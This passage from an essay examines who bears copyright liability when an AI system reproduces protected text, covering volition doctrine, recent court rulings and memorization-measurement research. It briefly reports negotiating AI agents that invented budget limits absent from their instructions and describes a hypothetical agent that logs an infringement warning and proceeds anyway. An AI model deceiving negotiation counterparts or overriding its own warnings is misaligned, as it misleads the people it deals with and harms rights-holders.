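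Clarida (2024), in *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, sides with Newman. He explains *Cablevision* through the tort doctrine of intervening causes. The company's system was one cause of the recordings, but the customer's later, independent choice of a program broke the chain of responsibility. Sagan's brother-in-law made no such independent choice, so Clarida would have held Sagan liable too.

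On this reading, a court does not need to ask whether an AI system has a will. Courts already hold people who work with dynamite or keep wild animals strictly liable for the harm that results, without asking whether the dynamite or the animal acted volitionally. Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer, by contrast, argue that a machine might itself meet the volition requirement, if only the function of a mental state matters in law.

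Haviv and colleagues rely on *Netcom*, *CoStar* and *Cablevision* to argue that whoever prompts a model supplies the volitional act. They mainly dispute the idea that a model's weights are already a copy, arguing that extracting a text shows only that somebody could make a copy with further deliberate effort. They concede that generative models "are not recording machines" and that an output can infringe in its own right.

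Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has gone further in court, arguing that any infringing answers result from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity" (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits*, 2026). The company called the newspapers' prompts highly atypical and driven by litigation.

The comparison with a video recorder has an obvious weakness. A *Cablevision* customer got the program they picked, but someone using an AI search engine only asks a question, and the system selects the expression, as Spencer West's *Is Perplexity’s ‘no volition’ copyright strategy a clever legal shield* points out.

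Taken literally, the button test would make the parent the direct infringer, because the parent typed the request and pressed Enter. Not knowing the song would be no excuse. Clarida's approach instead looks at causation. He quotes New York's standard jury instructions, under which another person's act relieves a defendant of responsibility if a reasonably prudent person would not have foreseen that kind of act. A chatbot's developer expects requests for lullabies, so it is hard to see how the parent's request could relieve the developer of responsibility.

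Sean Pager, a law professor at Michigan State University, expects a user's liability to depend in most cases on the prompt and on the user's actual or inferred intent. In *A Deep Look at Copyright’s Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Goranin (2025) treats volition as proximate causation and explores how a developer's precautions might matter.

Courts have not settled the matter. In December 2025, Judge Stein in New York ruled that plaintiffs suing OpenAI could state a viable infringement claim based on AI-generated outputs (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*). A ruling at that stage only allows the claim to go forward.

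### Making the system the infringer

In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Michael Goodyear tells a story very like the lullaby case. A student named Shane asks Claude for a love song for his boyfriend, sets the words to music and posts a recording that gets 100,000 views. He doesn't realize that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story".

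Goodyear thinks that in most such cases neither Shane nor the developer acted with volition. Shane wanted a generic love song, and developers generally try to prevent infringing outputs. The Copyright Office refuses to register AI-generated works because, it says, users and developers do not control the specific expression. Goodyear thinks the same lack of control should count against treating them as direct infringers.

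He would therefore make the AI system the direct infringer, as a fictitious legal person. This does not imply that the system has a mind, just as legal personality does not imply that a corporation has one. Human knowledge and intent would matter next, when a court decides who else is liable. A user or developer who encouraged the infringement would be liable, as would a developer who learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, and did not act to stop similar outputs. Goodyear calls this a notice-and-revision test.

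A professor of management and analytics at New York University replies in *AI and Copyright Law* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) that the user should stay responsible and could have run the lyrics through plagiarism software. That seems fair to ask of someone who publishes a song, but it's a lot to ask of a parent at a child's bedside.

A law professor at the University of Texas objects in the same discussion that legal personality has no useful purpose here. Corporations use it to pool resources, but an AI system has no money to pay damages. The professor calls the proposal a "conceptual scarecrow" that really serves to limit what developers owe. Full liability would push developers to block many lawful uses, while a duty only to respond to complaints would not cover the choices they make when they design the system. The professor would require reasonable precautions in design,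 which is close to what Ayres and Balkin want.

The Supreme Court has since removed much of the support for Goodyear's second step. Previously, a party that knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it could be liable as a contributory infringer. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, record companies sued an internet provider over its subscribers' infringements. According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the opinion as requiring that the provider "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows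 Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), which discusses what the decision means for AI developers, points out that knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough.

If the developer had received a complaint about the lullaby a month before the parent's request and ignored it, the company would be liable under Goodyear's test. After *Cox*, ignoring the complaint would not by itself make the company a contributory infringer, and the direct infringer would be a program with no money to pay damages. The songwriter might still argue vicarious liability, which requires supervision and a direct financial interest. But Goodyear rejects treating the developer and the program like an employer and employee, because he thinks that would make developers liable for everything.

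The ruling also affects the volition rule. In a 2014 dissent, Justice Scalia wrote that the rule is meant to sort claims into direct and secondary liability, not to excuse defendants. Copyhype argues that if courts narrow secondary liability, they should reconsider who counts as a direct infringer and allow for more than one. The argument is persuasive for the lullaby, because otherwise the songwriter could reliably sue only the parent. The reach of *Cox* is in dispute. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that film studios suing the image generator Midjourney say the decision leaves room for claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement.

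### The library comparison

These legal arguments mostly assume that models lack intentions. Philosophers have tried to explain how a system without intentions could produce text that makes sense. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and defend it as strongly as they can before raising a problem for it.

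Their defense depends on where words get their meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the biographer has beliefs and intentions about him. Lederman and Mahowald call this basic reference. The same word in the thousandth printed copy refers to him derivatively, through a causal chain that leads back to the biographer. Nobody has to supervise the chain, so if a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy is still about Shakespeare.

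Some very simple language models work like that photocopier. A model that chose each word based on the previous 999 would usually have only one continuation in its data, so it would copy long passages outright. A model that picked words at random might produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but Lederman and Mahowald do not think that string would mean anything. They compare it to sand dunes blown into the shape of writing.

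Modern models also produce sensible sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald explain this by saying that the models respond to whether their training text was intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would presumably output gibberish. So both the individual words and their order get their meaning from human writers.

This view easily explains the lullaby's reproduced verse, in the same way that it explains a photocopy. The line about writing it just for the child seems harder to explain, since she appears nowhere in the training data. But Lederman and Mahowald count the prompt among the human texts that a model draws on, and the parent's prompt mentioned her. The claim of authorship would be false, but nobody would have lied. The model would have no familiarity, source knowledge or aim to investigate, because a library has none of these. Its ignorance would also differ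 from Kern's, because he could have noticed what he missed and the model could not.

Names that a model makes up pose a problem for this view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had used it for him before, so the reference cannot come from earlier uses.

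A defender of the library view could look for human intentions elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- Human feedback during training might supply them, but they expect that models without such training could do the same task.
- The creators might have intended the outputs to be meaningful, as a thermometer's maker intends every reading to count as a temperature. Yet it would be odd if two identical models differed in whether their words had meaning because one team wanted a chatbot and the other a tool for scoring sentences.
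- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But if a random process happened to generate the same prompt, the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- The reader might supply the meaning. They find this the most promising reply, but it has trouble explaining why identical marks in the sand would mean nothing.

A simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well. An explanation is good if it is simple and predicts what the system would do in other circumstances, such as how it would answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have intentions,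 though they do not claim that the theory is true.

The evidence is modest. It consists of one exchange with GPT-4 and only an expectation that models can pass a harder test, which involves naming the parts of a newly drawn picture. Even a convincing result would not show that a model meant to reproduce a lullaby. An interpretationist would have to compare that explanation with others, such as that the model aimed only to produce a suitable bedtime song. Still, the Starlight game poses a problem for the view that models can never have anything like source knowledge, because the model had to use facts about Robespierre without naming him.

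### Does an objective standard avoid questions about the system?

Under an objective standard, a court doesn't have to decide whether a model has intentions, but it still needs to know how the model produced the verse. If the sixty words matched the song by coincidence, there was no copying, and it doesn't matter what precautions anyone took. If the verse came from the song, a court applying the causal version of the volition rule needs to know how much the prompt contributed. An expert could test this by running the parent's request many times, then varying it. If many different bedtime requests produced the same verse, the parent's wording would have contributed little.

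Ascribing intent also requires facts about somebody's knowledge. The tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite for this strategy treats people as having wanted a result if they go ahead knowing that it is substantially certain, so a court must first find that someone had that knowledge. The developer is the obvious candidate, though it may know that its model will reproduce some protected text without knowing which. Ayres and Balkin's own presumption is looser, since it covers any reasonable and foreseeable consequence. Under that presumption, a court would need evidence of how often ordinary requests lead the model to reproduce protected text.

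Under a negligence standard, the court would ask which precautions were available. One is a filter that compares outputs with training texts, which works regardless of what happens inside the model. If engineers also found an internal signal that differs when a model is reciting, a developer could use it to stop the verse before it reached the parent, and ignoring it might be unreasonable. The court could treat the signal much like a smoke detector reading in a fire case, without deciding whether the model knew anything.

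## The view that a machine's own states can count

A court that treats a model's internal signal as an instrument reading still looks for knowledge and intent only in people. But Chatterjee and Fromer (2019), in *Minds, Machines, and the Law*, argue that a copying machine could satisfy copyright's volition requirement through its own workings, which would make the company behind it the direct infringer. Several papers from 2026 discuss similar questions about intent.

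### What a mental state does and how it feels

Chatterjee and Fromer read volition as the mental state that makes a movement a willed act rather than a spasm. They think this is equivalent to Judge Newman's causal reading, because a court must know what counts as an act before it can ask whose act caused the copy. On their reading, the case law oddly treats people as always having volition, even when they copy subconsciously, while some courts write as if machines never have it. The *Cablevision* court said that an employee who made a copy on request would act volitionally, whereas a system "automatically obeys commands and engages in no volitional conduct".

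They test this with a thought experiment. Suppose people replaced every server on the internet, copying each message that arrived and passing it on. This network would do exactly what the present one does, only much more slowly. Under *Cablevision*, there would be volition at every point in the human network and none in the automated one, even though the human network adds only people's awareness that they are copying.

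Philosophers have argued for decades about whether that addition matters. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. The person receives notes in Chinese, looks up their shapes, and writes and passes out the shapes the rulebook prescribes. Readers outside think a native speaker wrote the replies, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Daniel Dennett replied that the whole system understands Chinese even if the person inside it does not. Others replied that a program simulating a brain in enough detail would understand. Chatterjee and Fromer do not need to take a side, because Searle grants that the room behaves just as a Chinese speaker would.

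The main distinction behind this view comes from David Chalmers. Pain has functional properties, since damage to the body typically causes it and it makes people recoil and say "ow". It also has a conscious property, which is that it hurts. A thermometer detects heat but feels nothing. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of a being with every functional property of a human mind and no experience at all. In people, the functional and conscious properties usually occur together, so legislators and judges have rarely had to decide which of them a legal rule requires.

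### Which of the two copyright needs

Chatterjee and Fromer think the answer depends on what each area of law is for. Someone could reasonably hold that criminal punishment requires a conscious wrongdoer, or that only a conscious being can own rights as an author. They tentatively hypothesize that consciousness matters when the law treats an actor as a rights-holder or a responsible agent, but that function may be enough when the law merely protects other people from what the actor does. Infringement rules are of the second kind, since they protect authors from copiers.

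The dominant American theory of copyright, which is economic, also supports this view. It holds that liability exists to discourage copying, and a copier can respond to incentives without feeling anything. In any case, the company pays, and a court can require that for what its machine did without regarding the machine as a moral agent.

Chatterjee and Fromer's argument from subconscious copying is weaker. Michael Bolton was held liable even though the jury did not need to find that he knew he was copying, so they ask why copyright would require any awareness at all. But Bolton was awake and knew that he was writing a song, even if he may not have known where it came from. Chatterjee and Fromer acknowledge that these are different senses of "conscious". The law could consistently require that a conscious being wrote the song without requiring that the songwriter recognized its source.

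A follower of Searle would object that performing a function is not the same as understanding. On this view, a program that sorts verses into "protected" and "free" has not evaluated them, because it does not know what a verse is. Chatterjee and Fromer leave this objection largely unanswered, since they postpone the question of whether a state must be about something to count in law. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 article on AI and legal intent, reply that the law has never required intent to originate with whoever has it. A corporation's intent, for example, comes from its employees.

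That reply works as long as the sorting is reliable, because copyright owners want fewer unlicensed copies and do not care whether the sorter understands the text. The objection is stronger when a program that only matches strings makes a mistake that no one who understood the text would make, such as letting a copied verse through because a few words have changed. But this is a difference in what the program can do, so a functional test can account for it.

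### Pause, evaluate, decline

Chatterjee and Fromer suggest that the relevant function is the capacity to pause before copying, judge whether the material is likely to be the kind that copyright protects, and decline to copy it. A basic photocopier can't do this, because it copies whatever is on the glass. They think a more sophisticated computer could, and mention bots that fetch songs and programs that make new art from existing art. They also consider a stricter version, in which the machine must be able to judge whether the copying is fair use, but in 2019 they thought that was far off. Chatbots now write fair use analyses on request, though this does not show that the analysis controls their output.

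The milder version of this view needs an adjustment for language models. Copyright protects a new lullaby as much as an old one, so a machine that could identify only the type of material would have to refuse all requests for verse or none. It needs to detect whether the words belong to somebody else, and how well it can do that depends on its design.

A bare model runs with only the procedure that samples each token, so no separate step reviews the finished verse before the parent sees it. Training may have given the model one way to decline, by teaching it to refuse requests for the lyrics of a named song, but the parent's request gave it no reason to refuse. The model would probably fail the test for the lullaby, unless it had some internal signal of recitation that could change what it wrote. The test is even harder to meet for any copy held in the weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in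 Generative AI Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a court would find no volition behind such a copy, since no one decided to make it.

A model with an output filter has a better claim to volition. The filter compares the verse with an index of known works and withholds it if the match is long enough. This process, however mechanical, includes a pause, an evaluation and a power to decline. Suppose the filter blocks only runs of forty identical words. If the model changed two words, one a third of the way through the verse and the other two-thirds, no identical run would be longer than about twenty words and the filter would let the verse through. The system would resemble a copy shop employee who looks at a page and misses the copyright notice. Under the test, the company would have made the copy.

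An agent that checks its sources would draft the verse, search the web for its lines, read the results and then decide what to send. If it found the lyrics page and sent the verse anyway, it would have source knowledge as well as volition. If the search found nothing, the company would still be the direct infringer, because volition requires only an opportunity to decline.

Perplexity's search engine also reads web pages before it answers, so a court applying this test would have to ask what the system could evaluate and refuse. The company's argument that its users supply the volition would not settle the matter.

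In July 2026, a federal court in California took a different approach, treating an AI as its users' tool. Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026) describes the case, in which a publisher of nursing exam materials complained that AI tools on the study platform Quizlet were reproducing its content. The tools make study guides from material that users select or upload. The court ruled for Quizlet, finding that the volition lay with the users. The ruling helps the developer in the lullaby case less, because the parent supplied none of the song.

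German law can apply to the provider directly, without relying on the machine's own states. On July 31, 2026, a Munich court ruled on a complaint by the music collecting society GEMA against Suno, which runs an AI music generator. According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited Suno itself from reproducing the compositions at issue through its outputs.

### Would adding safeguards make a company more exposed?

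Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 verses a machine would otherwise recite. Under the pause-and-decline test, a company that installs the filter directly infringes five times, while a company with no filter releases all 100 verses and never directly infringes, because its machine could not decline.

Chatterjee and Fromer worry that companies would "design around" liability by keeping their machines simple, and they ask whether the law should require machines that can evaluate what they copy. A machine could instead flag material for a human reviewer, but then it could no longer do much of the work that people want to automate.

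Companies can point to *CoStar*, in which the court refused to hold the property listings site's screening of photographs against it. The court called the employees' look at each photograph "so cursory as to be insignificant", and said that if the look had any effect, it made infringement less likely. This is good policy but fits the test poorly, because those employees had the opportunity to pause and decline that is supposed to count as volition.

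A more promising reply is to ask what the company could have built rather than what it built. *Contributory Copyright Infringement*, an article about secondary liability, argues that AI companies differ from passive internet providers because they can monitor, filter and alter their training data, and so prevent infringing outputs. A company would gain nothing by leaving out the filter, because it would still have the power to add one. But under this test the machine's own capacities hardly matter, which makes it much like the negligence standard that Ayres and Balkin favor.

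Chatterjee and Fromer are tempted by a more radical change, under which choosing to offer the copying technology might be enough to count as volition. Copyhype likewise argues that companies should not escape direct liability just because they automate a service or design it so that a user has to start it.

Safeguards also help a company under other rules. After *Cox*, contributory liability depends on intent, and a company that pays for a filter to block infringement is harder to portray as wanting it. Quizlet had removed 3,881 sets of study materials after the publisher complained, and the court held that Quizlet would have qualified for a statutory safe harbor even if it had otherwise been liable.

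By contrast, Thompson Coburn reports that a Connecticut jury awarded $75.3 million against another study platform, Course Hero, and rejected its safe harbor defense. Course Hero had removed a university's copyright information from uploaded documents, added its own branding and sold access to them. Quizlet also intervened in what users uploaded, but it did so to take down infringing material.

### Attributing intent without personhood

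Volition determines only who made the copy. To decide when an AI system's conduct should count as intentional, Gervais and Nay look at how courts use intent in other areas of law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations of crimes by pooling what several employees knew, or by imputing one agent's state of mind to the firm. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility. They argue that courts should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular rule, not whether the system really has intentions.

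Counting a machine's own states does not require treating the machine as a legal person. Gervais and Nay distinguish status (rights and personhood) from attribution (whose act something was and with what intent). In their words, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target". Like Ayres and Balkin, they compare the company to an employer. Goodyear would instead make the system itself the infringer. Gervais and Nay object to personhood partly because it may shift blame away from the people who control the system.

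They list five factors that would support treating conduct as intentional, and these give mixed results for the lullaby:

- **Autonomy.** The parent asked for a lullaby and the model selected every word, so there was a wide gap between the instruction and the result.
- **Persistence.** The model produced the verse in one attempt, so there were no obstacles that could reveal what it was pursuing.
- **Inducing reliance.** The statement that the chatbot wrote the verse just for the child encourages the parent to treat it as new.
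- **Opacity.** If the developer can't explain where the verse came from, a court might draw an inference against it.
- **Context.** A child is involved, but a bedtime song is hardly a high-risk use.

A court would therefore consider the false claim of authorship for its effect on the parent, even though the claim is poor evidence of what happened inside the model. But one would also expect a wide gap between request and result if nobody, including the model, meant to reproduce this verse. The model's autonomy may be a good reason to make the company pay, but it doesn't show that the copying was deliberate.

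Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In the first, they told an AI agent to build a web server with a login system, then made it deal with missing software, permission errors and corrupted settings. The agent changed methods and sometimes programming languages, but it never changed its goal in fifty trials. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software license 100 times and always reached a deal. Some agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

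These results are evidence of flexible pursuit of a goal, and the invented budget limits show that an agent can choose dishonest means that nobody specified. They are less useful for understanding copying, because the experimenters supplied the goals, whereas the question about the lullaby is whether reproducing the verse was ever a goal. The method is also somewhat circular, because Claude Code, an AI coding agent, built and ran the experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering.

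### Evidence about people, or a fact about the machine?

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses the machine's behavior only as evidence about the people behind it. It treats a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as evidence of how much care the developer took.

In their example, a user asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches other programs that copy large amounts of protected material. According to its files, the developer rewarded CreatorBot for actions that "maximize data acquisition and synthesis speed" and made legal compliance a lower priority. CreatorBot's log contains a warning of probable infringement and shows that it went ahead. Its only safeguard is a list of known pirate sites, although the developer could have used a filter that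 recognizes copyright notices on unfamiliar sites.

Mukherjee and Chang draw the people, companies and programs as points on a graph, with an arrow for each design choice or command. They give each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight. The developer's arrow is heavy. The user's is light, but it would be heavy if the user had told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

The weights record a judgment that somebody has already made, so the graph organizes the evidence but doesn't decide the case. This example is also easy because the log comes close to an admission. The lullaby's developer may have no such log, and its training objective, predicting the next token, is common among language models. That objective is weak evidence that the company wanted this verse copied. The proposal also relies partly on contributory liability for knowing about infringement, which *Cox*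 has since narrowed.

Mukherjee and Chang call a robust safety design a "shield" because it shows that a company took reasonable care. They also say that the same design can help prove the company is able to control infringement, which can make it lose a statutory safe harbor.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring a system directly. An evaluator gives it 0 to 4 points each for purpose (P), foresight (F), volition (V), commitment over time (T) and coherence (C), then takes the average:

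Score = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

Volition here means starting actions without being told to, a stricter test than the copyright requirement. A score below 1 is level 0, and level 4 starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a system which drafts and revises contracts with little supervision would score about 3.0, or level 3. The parent's chatbot might get 2 for purpose, 2 for coherence, 1 for foresight and 0 for the rest, for an average of 1.0, at the bottom of level 1.

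Averaging the scores can hide a lack of foresight of the result, which is often central to legal intent. A system with no foresight and full marks for everything else would score 3.2 and reach level 3. The score also describes a system's general tendencies, not whether it intended a particular output. A level 0 model can recite a verse, and even a level 4 agent could recite one by accident.

Chiappetta and Mahari intend the levels as a guide to how much human oversight a system needs, and they say that nobody has yet validated the scale. Even for that purpose, the scale may wrongly suggest that a more careful system needs more supervision. The agent that checks its sources would probably outscore the bare model, because it anticipates a problem and starts a search that nobody requested.

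The proposals differ most clearly when the machine's capacities and the developer's diligence point in different directions:

| | Role of the machine's state | A good filter misses the verse | The developer never built a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and Fromer | It can satisfy the volition requirement and make the copying the company's act | The company is the direct infringer | The company is probably not the direct infringer |
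| Gervais and Nay | It is a reason to attribute the conduct, with intent, to the company | The company probably answers for the output | The company probably answers for the output |
| Mukherjee and Chang | It is evidence of how careful or culpable people were | The filter is evidence of care | The missing filter is evidence of carelessness |
| Chiappetta and Mahari | It is a property of the system that evaluators can measure | The score does not decide who pays | The score does not decide who pays |

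Direct infringement requires no fault, so the evidence that Mukherjee and Chang collect would matter mainly to secondary liability and damages. The disagreement could cost a company most in damages. Suppose the source-checking agent found the lyrics page, logged the match and sent the verse anyway, and no employee read the log. Mukherjee and Chang would use the log to show what the company should have known.

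Gervais and Nay's comparison with corporations could support a harsher result. If courts imputed the agent's information to the company as they impute an employee's, the company might face the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement even if no one there had ever heard of the song. Ayres and Balkin would reject this result. Gervais and Nay could also reject it, since they think the same conduct can count as intentional under one legal rule but not another.

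## Was the output copied, or could it have arisen independently?

Every way of holding somebody responsible for the lullaby assumes that the verse came from the song. A model leaves more evidence to examine than a songwriter, whose memory nobody can search for an earlier tune. Experts can search the model's training data, calculate how likely it is to produce a given passage and, at great expense, train a second model without that passage for comparison.

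### Access and similarity in court

Mukherjee and Chang's *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) mentions traditional evidence of access, such as sheet music sales, the reach of a broadcast and manuscripts delivered to a publisher. If two works are strikingly similar, a court will presume copying without proof of access, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *Presumption of Copying in AI Training* (2024). To be strikingly similar, the works must match so closely and in such particular ways that coincidence is not a believable explanation.

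For decades the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let strong evidence of access make up for weaker similarity. It cited this "inverse ratio rule" when it upheld the verdict against Michael Bolton. It abandoned the rule in 2020, in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*. The plaintiff, a trustee for the songwriter Randy Wolfe, claimed that Led Zeppelin had taken the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from "Taurus", which Wolfe wrote for his band Spirit. A jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not substantially similar, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

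The court thought the rule was illogical, because a songwriter who knows a song by heart can still write one that sounds nothing like it. The court also noted that streaming services have made most recordings available to everyone, so the rule gave works extra protection merely for being popular. Access is still evidence of copying, but it no longer reduces how much similarity a plaintiff has to show.

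*Morford v. Cattelan* (2024) limited what counts as access. The artist Joe Morford sued Maurizio Cattelan, known for taping a banana to a wall, over his own earlier work with a taped banana. An image of Morford's work had been on his public Facebook page for ten years, and had also appeared on his YouTube channel and in a blog post. According to Disruptive Competition Project, the Eleventh Circuit found the connection to Cattelan too speculative and wanted evidence that the work had had some success or publicity. Zacaroli took much the same view of songs online when he ruled for Ed Sheeran.

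### What access proves about a model trained on the web

Cattelan could easily have gone ten years without seeing Morford's Facebook page. A program that downloads web pages systematically is much less likely to miss one. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology industry policy blog, therefore suggests that a court could presume that a company that scraped the web copied whatever was publicly available. The company could rebut the presumption with records of which sites its program visited and when. It could also concede the copying and argue fair use.

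Mukherjee and Chang expect AI companies that are sued to call any overlap a coincidence and demand proof that the work was in the training data, which is more than the access test requires. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator, artists used a website that searches training sets to find their works, and the court let a claim of direct infringement go forward.

But proof that a song was in the training data is only limited evidence that an output was copied from it. Access is useful evidence when it separates likely copiers from unlikely ones. Kern had heard "Dardanella" over and over, and another composer might not have. If a model's training data includes nearly every lyric on the web, the model had access both to the songs it can recite and to the far larger number it can't. If the inverse ratio rule had survived, almost anyone with a web page could have asked for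 the lowest standard of similarity against almost any AI company.

Lack of access is much more informative. A model's training data has a cutoff date, which has no equivalent for a human songwriter. If the song came out after the cutoff and web search was off, the model cannot have copied it, however close the match.

### How likely is the model to produce the passage?

The usual test for memorized text is discoverable extraction. A researcher takes a passage from the training data, splits it into a prefix and a suffix, and gives the model only the prefix. The model then continues by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. The passage counts as extracted if

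greedy continuation of the prefix = suffix

Testing whether a model reproduces a text under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, gives a yes-or-no answer that can mislead. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an openly available model. Its greedy continuation matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, then diverged because the correct next token was only the second most probable. With sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire suffix. A user who tried about six times would probably have seen it.

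Hayes and colleagues therefore measure probabilistic extraction. They calculate the probability q that one sample reproduces the whole suffix after the prefix, which is again the product of the token probabilities. Suppose the suffix has fifty tokens:

- If each token has a probability of 0.99, then q = 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. The model produces the passage more often than not.
- If each token has a probability of 0.3, then q = 0.3⁵⁰, or about 7 in 10²⁷. At a billion tries per second, the passage would take more than four billion years to appear, on average.

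A model that gives the correct next word a probability of 0.3 is guessing fairly well, but its chance of getting fifty words in a row right at that rate is practically zero. A long match is therefore strong evidence of memorization.

The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To make that chance at least 90% when q is 0.01, we need

n ≥ log(1 − 0.9) / log(1 − 0.01) ≈ 229.1

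so it takes 230 samples. An expert could apply this to the lullaby by running the parent's request 230 times. If the verse never came back, its probability after that request would very likely be below 1%. This would show that the verse is a rare response, not that it arose independently. To find out whether the model has memorized the song, the expert should instead use the song's own opening as the prefix, which the parent had no reason to type.

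It is less obvious how high q must be to indicate memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) address this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* by testing the model on text it cannot have seen. They took four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and paired each with a newer book by the same author. They removed passages in the newer books that quote older material. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". The most probable fifty-token passage left in each newer book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the author.

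That is between 0.29 and 0.38 per token, so the 0.3 in the calculation above is about the probability this model reaches on the most predictable prose it has never seen. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorized if its probability is above the threshold set by an author's new book. By this standard, Llama had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 tries. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a passage would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand tries per second. Cooper and colleagues would call a passage extractable only if it is memorized and likely to appear within a realistic number of tries.

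### Training a model without the text

Every test so far uses one model and infers from its behavior that it must have seen the passage. A more direct approach is to ask what the model would have done if it had not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

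Here S is a random selection of training documents, A(S) is the model trained on them, and M is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly. E is the average over many such models. If models trained on a verse predict 95% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 45%, the verse scores 0.50.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. Unusual text, such as tables, foreign languages and passages in capitals, scored highest for memorization. One report in capitals scored 0.65, and a news story about a suspended student scored 0.28. Stock-option notices written from a template scored below 0.04, because a model can learn the template from any of them.

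This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on copying in fact, but it could mislead a court about a popular song. Suppose the lyrics appear on thirty websites and a researcher removes one page. The model still learns the words from the other 29, so the page's score is close to zero. In one of the collections, documents with near-duplicates tended to score lower the more duplicates they had (a correlation of −0.39). The low score means that no single page made the difference, but the model may still have needed to see the lyrics somewhere to produce them. To test that, the researcher would have to remove every copy.

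Zhang and colleagues also measure how much each training document improves a model's predictions of other text, including text generated by a model. In principle, this could trace the lullaby to its source. But popular lyrics appear on many pages, so the measured influence would be divided among them. The method also requires training hundreds of versions of the model, which nobody is likely to do with a commercial chatbot for a lawsuit about one verse.

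### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used probabilistic extraction to measure how much of particular books a model has memorized. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They picked half of the books at random. The other half included famous titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

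For each book, they prompted a model with fifty tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce the next fifty. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* took about 27,000 calculations. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

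Most models had memorized almost none of the text of most books, but there were striking exceptions. The table shows what share of each book falls within passages of at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
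| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |

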